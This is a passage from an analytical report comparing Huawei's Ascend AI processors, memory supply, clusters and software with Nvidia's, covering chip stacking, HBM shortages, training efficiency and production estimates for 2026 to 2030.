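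The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. The 950DT, the version of the processor with faster memory, can move 4 terabytes of data a second, comparable to the H100 and half as much as the B300.

Huawei's chips have become worse value compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, by September. If the B300 still costs $40,000, it now offers more than six times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Huawei can charge this much partly because its Chinese customers cannot legally import the B300.

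Epoch AI expects the gap in arithmetic per processor between Nvidia and Huawei to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin generation takes over. It thinks the Ascend 970 will be the first Huawei processor to come close to the B200, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind. These comparisons use theoretical maximum performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

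### LogicFolding and the Kirin 9050 Pro

LogicFolding is Huawei's way of fitting more transistors into a chip without shrinking them. In an ordinary chip, all the transistors lie in one plane and signals travel sideways between them. LogicFolding divides a circuit between two bonded dies, so some signals can travel a short distance vertically instead.

This works only if the two dies have a very large number of connections between them. Makers of stacked memory generally join layers with small balls of solder, but even these are too big and too far apart for a fast logic circuit split between dies. Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads on one die directly to those on the other. In Huawei's first version, the pads are 1.5 micrometres apart.

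That version is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei launched in September 2026. Tingbo He reports that it has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in its predecessor, an increase of more than 50% without a new process node. (Huawei evidently calculates density differently from Epoch AI, whose figure for the same SMIC process is 113 million.)

Huawei calculates this improvement by counting the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports on photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights, which show two dies of about 121 mm² each. The previous generation's die measured 122 mm². Folding saves space and shortens wires, but it uses more wafers, because Huawei needed about twice as much silicon to get one and a half times as many transistors. The number of transistors per square millimetre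 of silicon that SMIC has to produce fell from 155 million to 119 million.

Huawei's power claims also depend on how it made the comparison. Huawei says the chip's fastest processor cores use 41% less power than before at equal performance, and that their top speed is 13% higher. But these figures come from different settings, so users can't get the full power saving and the higher speed at once. For the power figure, Huawei ran the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so the lower setting alone would save 1 − (2.5/2.75) × (0.9/1.1)², or about 39%. If the performance really is equal, folding still helped by letting the chip do the same work at a lower speed and voltage.

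Teardowns suggest that the Kirin is a fairly cautious first step. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes what the technology channel Geekerwan found when it had a laboratory slice the chip open. The upper die does most of the computing and appears to use SMIC's N+3 process. The lower die holds cache (small, fast memory that keeps data close to the processor cores) and the input and output circuits, and seems to use the older N+2. About 80,000 vertical wires carry power and signals through the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

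AMD sells processors with a separate die of cache bonded to the logic. The Kirin goes further by spreading each of its major blocks across both dies. In the fastest core, most of the circuits that do the calculations sit directly above the cache they use. Still, the name "folded logic" is slightly generous, because the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits, as Downing (2026) also notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. Tingbo He acknowledges that Huawei folded only selected critical paths, the slowest chains of circuits, which limit how fast the whole chip can run.

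Starting with cache was sensible because it gives off less heat than busy logic, tolerates defects better, and loses little from an older process. But the Kirin is not yet a test of the harder case, stacking two busy layers of logic.

### Why a large AI processor is harder to fold

Folding takes away the main advantage of chiplets because Huawei's method bonds whole wafers before cutting them into dies, so a good die may end up on top of a bad one. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, 49% of stacks made from two 137 mm² phone dies would work, compared with 12% for two 400 mm² dies and between 1 and 2% for two 800 mm² dies. These figures exclude bonding failures.

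A manufacturer could test the dies first and bond only the good ones, but it would have to place them one at a time with extreme accuracy. It could also include spare circuits that replace faulty ones. Tingbo He says this redundancy brings the yield of Huawei's process to nearly 100%, though that figure seems to describe the bonding rather than the finished chip. An observer quoted by IT之家 suspects that overall yields are still low, because Huawei puts the 9050 Pro only in the most expensive models of its Mate 90 series. This is weak evidence, since phone makers often reserve their best processor for expensive models.

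Heat is the other big problem. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, which is less than 0.1 watts per square millimetre for a die the size of the Kirin's. An AI processor that drew 400 watts over 800 square millimetres would produce about six times as much heat per square millimetre. With a second layer of logic, the same area would have to shed the heat of both layers, and heat from the layer further from the cooler would have to pass through the other.

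Other companies faced these problems before Huawei. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Nvidia and TSMC responded to the announcement by pointing out that the industry had used such stacking for a decade. It also mentions Intel's Lakefield, a stacked chip that failed because of heat and poor yields.

In the abstract of a September 2026 paper, listed in ChinaXiv's *“韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026), Tingbo He calls heat "the sharpest concern" but argues that shorter wires should make a folded chip cooler, because most of the energy in a chip goes into moving data. The argument is reasonable, and the Kirin supports it for phones. It is less convincing for AI processors, because the measurements come from a small chip with a relatively cool lower layer. Chip design software is also a problem because it treats each die separately, and Huawei is still developing tools that can handle two layers as one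 circuit.

Huawei plans to first use LogicFolding in an AI processor with the Ascend 990, around 2030, after practising on several more generations of phone chips. It can still buy most of the necessary bonding equipment abroad. By 2031 it hopes to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre, which it considers equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. TSMC expects to begin mass production at that node in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Even if Huawei meets its target, its transistors will still be 5 to 7 nm class, so the chip will probably use more power and cost more than a single-layer chip with 1.4 nm transistors.

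Nvidia also plans to stack logic, and sooner. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly have two layers made with TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that this would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, while that year's Ascend processors would have 137 million. Other chipmakers can stack logic too, so stacking can't close the gap unless Huawei is better at it.

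Huawei may benefit more from stacking memory on top of logic. Data could then enter across the whole face of the die instead of only at its edges, and the number of connections would grow as fast as the computing power. Tingbo He expects this to become the main source of progress after 2030.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

Memory currently limits Huawei's production more than logic does. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all its available logic dies. They expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000 if it had only Chinese HBM. They also noted that in trade talks with Washington, Beijing had asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

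Foreign HBM had hidden the shortage until then. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those few weeks. Together with earlier purchases and stacks from smaller suppliers, that gave Chinese companies about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

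Like the reactor fuel that Iraq planned to divert, this was a supply that its owner could use only once. Epoch AI expects the last of it to go into processors in 2026. Most of it is also an older type of HBM that does not suit the 950DT, so Huawei has had to keep making 910Cs to use it up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's processors for 2026 get their memory from these sources:

| Processor | Source of memory | Estimated number |
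|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about one processor in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a third depend on foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

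The estimate for Chinese HBM may also be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei brands its memory HiBL and HiZQ but has not explained who makes it or where. If Chinese suppliers made less HBM than Epoch AI estimates, Huawei either produced fewer 950DTs or used more smuggled memory in them.

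Prices suggest that the shortage is severe. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year (cited in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). At that price, the four stacks a 950DT needs would cost $16,000, more than two-fifths of what Huawei was quoting for the whole card in September. The $4,000 figure comes from one anonymous broker, but Reuters' sources also said that Chinese buyers typically pay several times as much as buyers elsewhere.

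Huawei does not seem to expect memory supply to improve soon. According to Stan, it has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

### China's own HBM

Making HBM in China would be replication rather than an alternative route. Each stack of HBM consists of dies of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, with vertical wires running through them. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, has the best chance of producing it.

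Yield losses multiply here as well. If each layer had a 95% chance of surviving the stacking, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 54% of twelve-layer ones. Epoch AI thinks CXMT can mass-produce eight-layer stacks more easily than twelve-layer ones. That would explain why Huawei lists a version of the 950DT with 96 gigabytes (GB) of memory as well as one with 144 GB. Both have four stacks, but those in the 96 GB version probably have fewer layers.

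CXMT already has the factories to make a great deal of ordinary memory, but its problem is converting them to HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that it could start 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Processors are finished about five months after their HBM wafers are started, so the increase during 2026 will mostly raise processor production in 2027. Packaging companies can take over part of the work. JCET and Tongfu have been building capacity to make the vertical wires and stack the dies, steps that South Korean memory makers do themselves.

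Memory quality is improving too. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027. Huawei is designing its own HBM. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, reports that in February 2027 the company will present a version with twice as many data connections as HBM4, the newest standard. A conference paper shows that Huawei can design such memory, but not that it can produce millions of units.

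Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei will also have to share the Chinese supply with Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will shrink from 75% to 65% over those two years.

### A processor designed for slower memory

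Huawei has also found a way to do part of the work without HBM. Its Ascend 950PR contains the same logic dies as the 950DT, but its memory moves only 1.6 TB/s, half as much as the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks the memory is similar to LPDDR, the cheap, low-power memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In a picture that seems to show the processor, the memory sits too far from the logic to be HBM, which supports Epoch AI's view.

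The design takes advantage of the two stages in which a language model answers a request. The model reads the whole request in the first stage, called prefill, and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in the second, called decode. During prefill, the processor handles thousands of tokens together, so it uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. During decode, it has to fetch the model's parameters again for every new token, along with a record of the conversation so far.

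Suppose that a model has 80 billion parameters of one byte each, uses all of them for every token, and has to read a request of 10,000 tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so prefill needs 1.6 quadrillion operations. At 1 PFLOPS this takes at least 1.6 seconds. Fetching the parameters once takes 0.05 seconds on the 950PR and 0.02 on the 950DT, so the slower memory hardly matters. But in decode, the processor has to fetch 80 GB for each token. The 950PR can do that at most 20 times a second, compared with 50 for the 950DT. (Real systems serve many users at once and share each fetch of the parameters among them, but they still have to read each user's conversation separately.)

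Using the 950PR for prefill therefore frees scarce HBM for the processors that do decode. In September the 950PR cost a little over 80,000 yuan, about a third of the price of the 950DT, although the two have the same logic dies. Memory presumably accounts for most of the difference. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has similar bandwidth and arithmetic performance to the 950PR, and Epoch AI thinks that American AI companies, which are not under sanctions, may also be using it for prefill.

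The 950PR is also much of the reason Huawei did better in 2026 than Patel and colleagues had expected. They predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends that year without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that it made 1.5 million, but half of those have no HBM. The prediction still looks about right for processors with HBM.

But slower memory does not remove the need for HBM. A company that buys 950PRs for prefill still needs other processors for decode, and longer answers need more decode. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for serving the leading models at scale and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many answers it has generated itself. They were writing about processors that handle both stages, so their objection applies less to one that does only prefill. Even so, only a limited number of 950PRs are useful without faster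 processors beside them. Huawei's published plans up to 2029 show no sign of another processor with such slow memory, though a continuing shortage could change that.

If CXMT expands as planned, memory will gradually become less of a constraint, and the weakness of each processor will become more of one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's processors will provide 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and about 9 times as much in 2028. Huawei could narrow that gap by putting more logic beside each stack of memory, but it would then need more dies from SMIC and larger packages to hold them.

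## Using larger clusters of weaker chips

A developer with weak processors can use more of them. AI companies already train their leading models on tens of thousands of processors. How well this works depends on how long the processors spend waiting for one another, and on how many of them Huawei can make.

### How processors share a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, the processors run a batch of text through the model, measure its errors and calculate a small correction, called a gradient, for every parameter. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each processor holds a copy of the whole model and works on its share of the batch. The processors then exchange their gradients and average them, so the copies stay identical.

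Suppose 1,000 processors spend 10 seconds of each step calculating and 1 second exchanging gradients. With 4,000 processors, each processes a quarter as much text, which takes 2.5 seconds. But the exchange still takes about a second, because every processor has to send and receive as many gradients as before. The step now takes 3.5 seconds instead of 11, so four times as many processors work only 3.1 times as fast. With 16 times as many, they work less than seven times as fast. A larger batch would give each processor more to do between exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves each update to the model.

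The largest models don't fit on one processor anyway. A model with 285 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 570 GB, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory. Engineers therefore also divide the model or its input:

- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer, so the processors have to exchange results within every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different processors, like stations on an assembly line.
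- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Different processors hold different experts, and the tokens travel between them.
- Context parallelism splits one very long text.

Each method wastes some time. In a pipeline, the last station sits idle until the first piece of work reaches it, and the first station runs out of work before the others. With p stations and m pieces of work, the idle share of time is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). With four stations and eight pieces, the processors are idle 3/11 of the time, or about 27%. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) uses this formula to explain why the company's engineers gave up pipelines.

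Small delays also matter more in a big cluster, because every processor has to wait for the slowest one. The China Telecom engineers found that background tasks on the ordinary computers beside the processors sometimes delayed a training step. Preventing those tasks from interfering made training 1–2% faster on 512 processors and 5–10% faster on 8,192.

Engineers measure a cluster's overall efficiency as model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the processors' theoretical speed that goes into calculations the model needs. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026), a study by Huawei and Zhejiang University, reports utilisation of 19.1% when training a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters on 384 Ascend 910Cs. The processors spent 65% of each training step calculating and 31% waiting for data. Utilisation was far below 65% because they calculated well below full speed and spent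 some of that time recalculating intermediate results that did not fit in memory.

### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell processors in one rack. An Ascend is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many processors. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the system's speed with 16-bit numbers at 300 PFLOPS. The Nvidia rack reaches about 180, so Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast. It also has 3.6 times as much memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

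In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 connected processors, but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Much of the trouble came from optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the longer cables. CloudMatrix 384 needs 6,912 of them. Huawei accepted these drawbacks, which Nvidia could avoid by making each processor stronger.

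The energy penalty is a little over two. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares the two systems' total power:

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Total power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per trillion operations a second | 0.81 W | 1.87 W | 2.3 |

Patel and colleagues' own ratios are slightly higher, at 4.1 for total power and 2.5 for power per unit of computation. The power penalty will probably grow. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, and Huawei would have to improve just as fast to keep the gap from widening.

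### What cheap electricity offsets

Even so, the extra electricity costs little. Enough Nvidia racks to match CloudMatrix 384 would draw about 243 kW, or 316 kW less. That difference comes to 2.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, Huawei's customer pays an extra $220,000 a year, or less than $600 per processor. By comparison, Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for one of its newer processors in September 2026.

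China also has the electricity to run such clusters. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI processors in 2026. They would need about 2.2 gigawatts if each drew as much power as a processor in CloudMatrix 384, including its share of the network and cooling. Patel and colleagues point out that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire American grid. They conclude that China's AI developers have enough power but are short of chips.

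Cheap electricity does not ease that shortage, and large clusters make it worse. CloudMatrix 384 contains 768 logic dies and 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with 144 dies and 576 stacks in the Nvidia rack. Huawei uses about 3.2 times as many stacks per unit of computation, although its stacks are older and smaller. This penalty is larger than the one for energy, and HBM is the component Huawei finds hardest to get.

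The network also has foreign parts. In their later study of Huawei's production, Patel and colleagues believe TSMC made CloudMatrix 384's switch chips, which Huawei ordered through shell companies and has been stockpiling. If SMIC had to make them instead, it would have fewer wafers for Ascend chips. China is strong in the rest of the networking equipment and makes most of it domestically.

### Full-speed and layered networks

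In an NVL72 rack, each of the 72 processors can send 900 gigabytes a second (GB/s) to the others, even when all of them send at once. Engineers call this a non-blocking network. Data for another rack has to use a separate network at 100 GB/s per processor, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack. CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking. Its links carry only 400 GB/s, but they connect more than five times as many processors at full speed.

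Huawei can't extend such a network to thousands of processors. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s in layers: 64 processors in a rack, 16 racks in a block of 1,024, and eight blocks in total. Huawei gives the bandwidth of each processor as 1,000 GB/s in each direction, more than Nvidia's 900 GB/s. But Epoch AI explains that this is only how fast a processor can put data into the network. Neighbours have short, direct links, while data for a distant processor passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Comparing the two bandwidth figures leaves out the capacity of those shared links.

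The useful figure would be the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other, but Huawei has not published it. Its recent demonstration wouldn't settle the matter either. The system Huawei prepared for an October conference had 1,024 processors in 16 cabinets, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). That is a single block, so it couldn't test the links between blocks, where congestion seems most likely.

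A non-blocking network suits work in which every processor exchanges a lot of data with every other, or in which nobody can predict which processors will need which data. Tensor parallelism is the clearest case, though it rarely needs more than a few dozen processors. A layered network suits work that engineers can arrange so that most of the traffic stays between nearby processors.

In China Telecom's training run, engineers divided the model's parameters among the processors inside each high-speed system, so that the constant fetching of parameters used the fast links. Each system held a full copy of the model, and only summed gradients crossed the links between systems. Those links are about ten times slower, according to Sun and colleagues, a drop similar to Nvidia's. In a test on 1,024 processors, this arrangement eliminated the pipeline and cut the time for each step from 36.4 to 31.8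 seconds.

Expert parallelism may be the best use for a very large system. If a model has hundreds of experts, spreading them over more processors leaves each processor with less to store and calculate, which helps when the processors are weak. According to Epoch AI, the messages between processors are tiny when a finished model is answering requests. Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long, so fast delivery matters more than wide links. Training is harder. In Sun and colleagues' run, sending tokens to experts took 19.5% of each step, more than any other kind of communication.

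Layered networks can work. Google connects up to 9,216 of its own AI processors in a network where the distance between processors also matters. But Google has had years to adapt its software to this, and its processors are much stronger than Huawei's. On paper, a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD does as much 4-bit arithmetic as about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 racks of them.

Larger clusters also break down more often. ChinaTechNews reports that a 1,000-processor version of the new system averages 300 hours between hardware failures. If failures are independent, 8,192 processors would have one about every 37 hours, and 100,000 would have one about every three hours. A failure usually forces the whole run to restart from its last saved state. Nvidia's clusters have the same problem, but they need fewer processors for the same work.

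Some Chinese customers may not want systems this large. More than 750 of the 384-processor systems are in use, which would account for some 290,000 Ascends. But Caixin's *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reported in February that complexity, high costs and weak demand could all hold back wider adoption. Prices have risen since then, which suggests that demand is no longer much of a worry.

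### The software gap and DeepSeek's failed run

Nvidia's processors run on CUDA, a set of programming tools that developers have used and improved for almost twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. The difference matters because software determines how the work is divided and how much of the communication between chips can happen while they calculate. On identical Nvidia racks, one common program for running language models produced nearly five times as many tokens a second as another.

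DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported by September 2025 that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

The hardware could clearly train a model of that kind. Huawei had trained its own, with 718 billion parameters, and described it in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025). But its researchers had designed the model for the processor. They narrowed the options to about 10,000 designs and simulated each on Ascend hardware before choosing the number and width of the layers. DeepSeek presumably used methods it had developed on Nvidia processors. That probably explains much of the difference, although neither company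 has given a full account of what went wrong.

Developers who move their code to Ascend still have to rewrite parts of it. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model for understanding and generating images, was trained and run entirely on Ascend chips. Its developers could automatically redirect most of the commands meant for Nvidia hardware, but they had to rebuild some of the attention code and the code that runs the experts, because the originals depended on software that doesn't exist for Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study from July, describes a similar problem with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The Ascend version is a separate project that replaces large parts of vLLM and supports only some of its features, depending on the release.

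The gap is probably narrowing. Huawei has published much of CANN's source code, and in September 2026 it released the code for training its openPangu-2.0 model (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). Epoch AI thinks a feedback loop could develop, in which Chinese companies short of processors push Ascend chips to their limits and Huawei fixes the faults they find. Nvidia gained much of its lead this way. But Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind, and Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can.

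### What developers have trained on Ascends

It helps to separate three kinds of work. Pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, needs the most computation. Post-training then adapts the model to follow instructions or solve problems. Inference means running the finished model for users. By mid-2026 Chinese companies were using domestic processors widely for inference, but nobody knew of a top Chinese model that had been pre-trained on them, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

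Post-training was further along. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the parameters, which is much more demanding than the common shortcut of adjusting only a few. But DeepSeek had already done the pre-training, which is the most expensive part.

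The largest pre-training run on Huawei's Ascend chips by another company seems to be China Telecom's. It used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to pre-train Xing 4, a model with 285 billion parameters that uses 17 billion for each token. China Telecom is now training a model with more than a trillion parameters. The Xing 4 run goes well beyond what DeepSeek managed with R2 and shows that an outside customer can now complete a large run on Ascends.

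Faisal (2026) points out in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* that China Telecom released a preview in late November without benchmark scores, so the model's quality remains unclear. Most 910Cs contain logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Faisal is too generous in calling the system fully domestic, "silicon to software". The run is good evidence for Huawei's networks and software, but it provides hardly any for Chinese manufacturing.

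Utilisation figures exist for several other runs. For comparison, the last row gives the figure that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports for a mixture-of-experts model trained on Nvidia's B300.

| Model | Processors | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, before tuning | About 4,000 Ascends | 18.9% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, after tuning | About 6,000 Ascends | 30.0% |
| 505-billion-parameter test (Sun and colleagues) | 384 Ascend 910Cs | 19.1% |
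| 7-billion-parameter test (Sun and colleagues) | 64 Ascend 910Cs | 48.0% |
| Beam | Nvidia B300s | 21% |

The small model did best because it has no experts, so its processors never had to send one another tokens to reach them. Tuning also helped a great deal. Huawei's engineers got 2.4 times as much work out of 1.5 times as many processors for Pangu Ultra MoE, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative gain in utilisation on a smaller model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues' software reached 48% utilisation, compared with 36% for a widely used alternative.

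These percentages are surprisingly close to Nvidia's. At 21% utilisation, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations a second. An Ascend 910C at 19.1% does about 135 trillion, so the B300 is 3.5 times as fast in practice, compared with 3.2 times on paper. If this were typical, Huawei's customers would lose little speed because of the software gap. But utilisation depends heavily on the model and the counting method, and a faster processor is harder to keep busy. The Ascend figures also come from Huawei's engineers or people working with them. An ordinary customer would probably do worse, at least at first, and the percentages exclude the time spent rewriting code.

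In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek and its rivals still trained their models largely on Nvidia processors, but used more domestic chips to run the finished models (published in The Straits Times as *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)). DeepSeek may soon try again to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. Industry sources told a Chinese newspaper in November that it intends to use them to train its next generation of models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Success would be stronger evidence than anything so far, because DeepSeek's models compete with the best in China and its earlier attempt failed.

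### How many processors there are to connect

A cluster can make up for weak chips only if enough of those chips are available. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI starts from memory because that is what limits production. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, works out which processor that memory fits, and divides by the amount each processor needs, allowing for losses in packaging. An Ascend 950 then counts as about 0.5 of an H100. The older 910C counts as about 0.8, since it can't work directly with 8-bit numbers and Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits instead. The total breaks down roughly as follows:

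| Processor | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR (slower memory) | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 160,000 |

The 950PR accounts for more than two-fifths of the total and is useful mainly for prefill. Processors well suited to training account for only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and two-thirds of that comes from 910Cs with foreign memory.

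The estimate has weak points besides the guesswork about smuggled memory. Its figure for the 950PR comes from a report of what Huawei planned to ship. The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units lends some support to the total, but that is also an expectation, not a count. Still, the errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

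Epoch AI also projects Huawei's output under different assumptions about memory:

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, only Chinese HBM | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, with very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

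Huawei's figures of almost 4% and 1% measure different things, so the drop may look worse than it is. The lower figure leaves out smuggled memory and processors without HBM, which Huawei would surely keep using to some extent. The smuggling case is illustrative, since it would require more than $40 billion of contraband in one year. The 2030 figure is a rough calculation that rests on guesses about a processor Huawei has not yet described.

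Nvidia's lead is also largest when measured by arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth matters more for generating long answers, and on that measure Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

### If memory were no obstacle

Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about logic dies. In September 2025 they estimated that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. They thought SMIC could supply more than a million dies using less than 10% of its capacity. Huawei was also building its own factories.

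Their figures do not contradict those of Epoch AI, which treats memory as the limit. They thought Huawei could make 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but even that many would equal only about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

An extreme case illustrates how much the weakness of each processor matters. Suppose SMIC used all 60,000 wafers a month for Ascend 950s and got 49 working dies from each wafer, the yield assumed earlier for dies of that size. After packaging losses, Huawei would have about 14 million processors a year, more than twice as many as Nvidia, but they would amount to 7 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of Nvidia's total. China would also have no capacity left for advanced phone chips and would need roughly 56 million working stacks of HBM.

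Huawei's own claims are mostly about systems. It says that its networks and designs can make up for weak individual processors, and it plans to connect as many as 100,000 processors in one cluster. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950s would equal about 15,000 B300s on paper. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September the company presented an architecture for a million processors and moved the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters. A million processors is two-thirds of the number Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Huawei admitted at the same event that it couldn't keep up with demand.

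DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for that processor in 2026.

A single project could still get a great deal from this limited output. China Telecom's 8,192 processors are equivalent to about 6,500 H100s, less than 1% of what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. If the government wanted one very large training run, it could assemble a cluster many times that size by making other customers wait. This wouldn't work for a whole industry, because its companies also need processors for experiments and for serving users. When MiniMax launched its M4 model in December 2026, the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 points out of 100 and said the main reason was a lack of computing power (Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

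## Getting the same result from less computation

A developer who cannot get more processors can look for methods that need less computation. Researchers define effective compute as physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the operations, 1,000 processors can do what 4,000 did with the old one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data as well as better algorithms toward efficiency, and suggests that data accounts for most of the gain.

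### How long a tenth of the hardware takes to catch up

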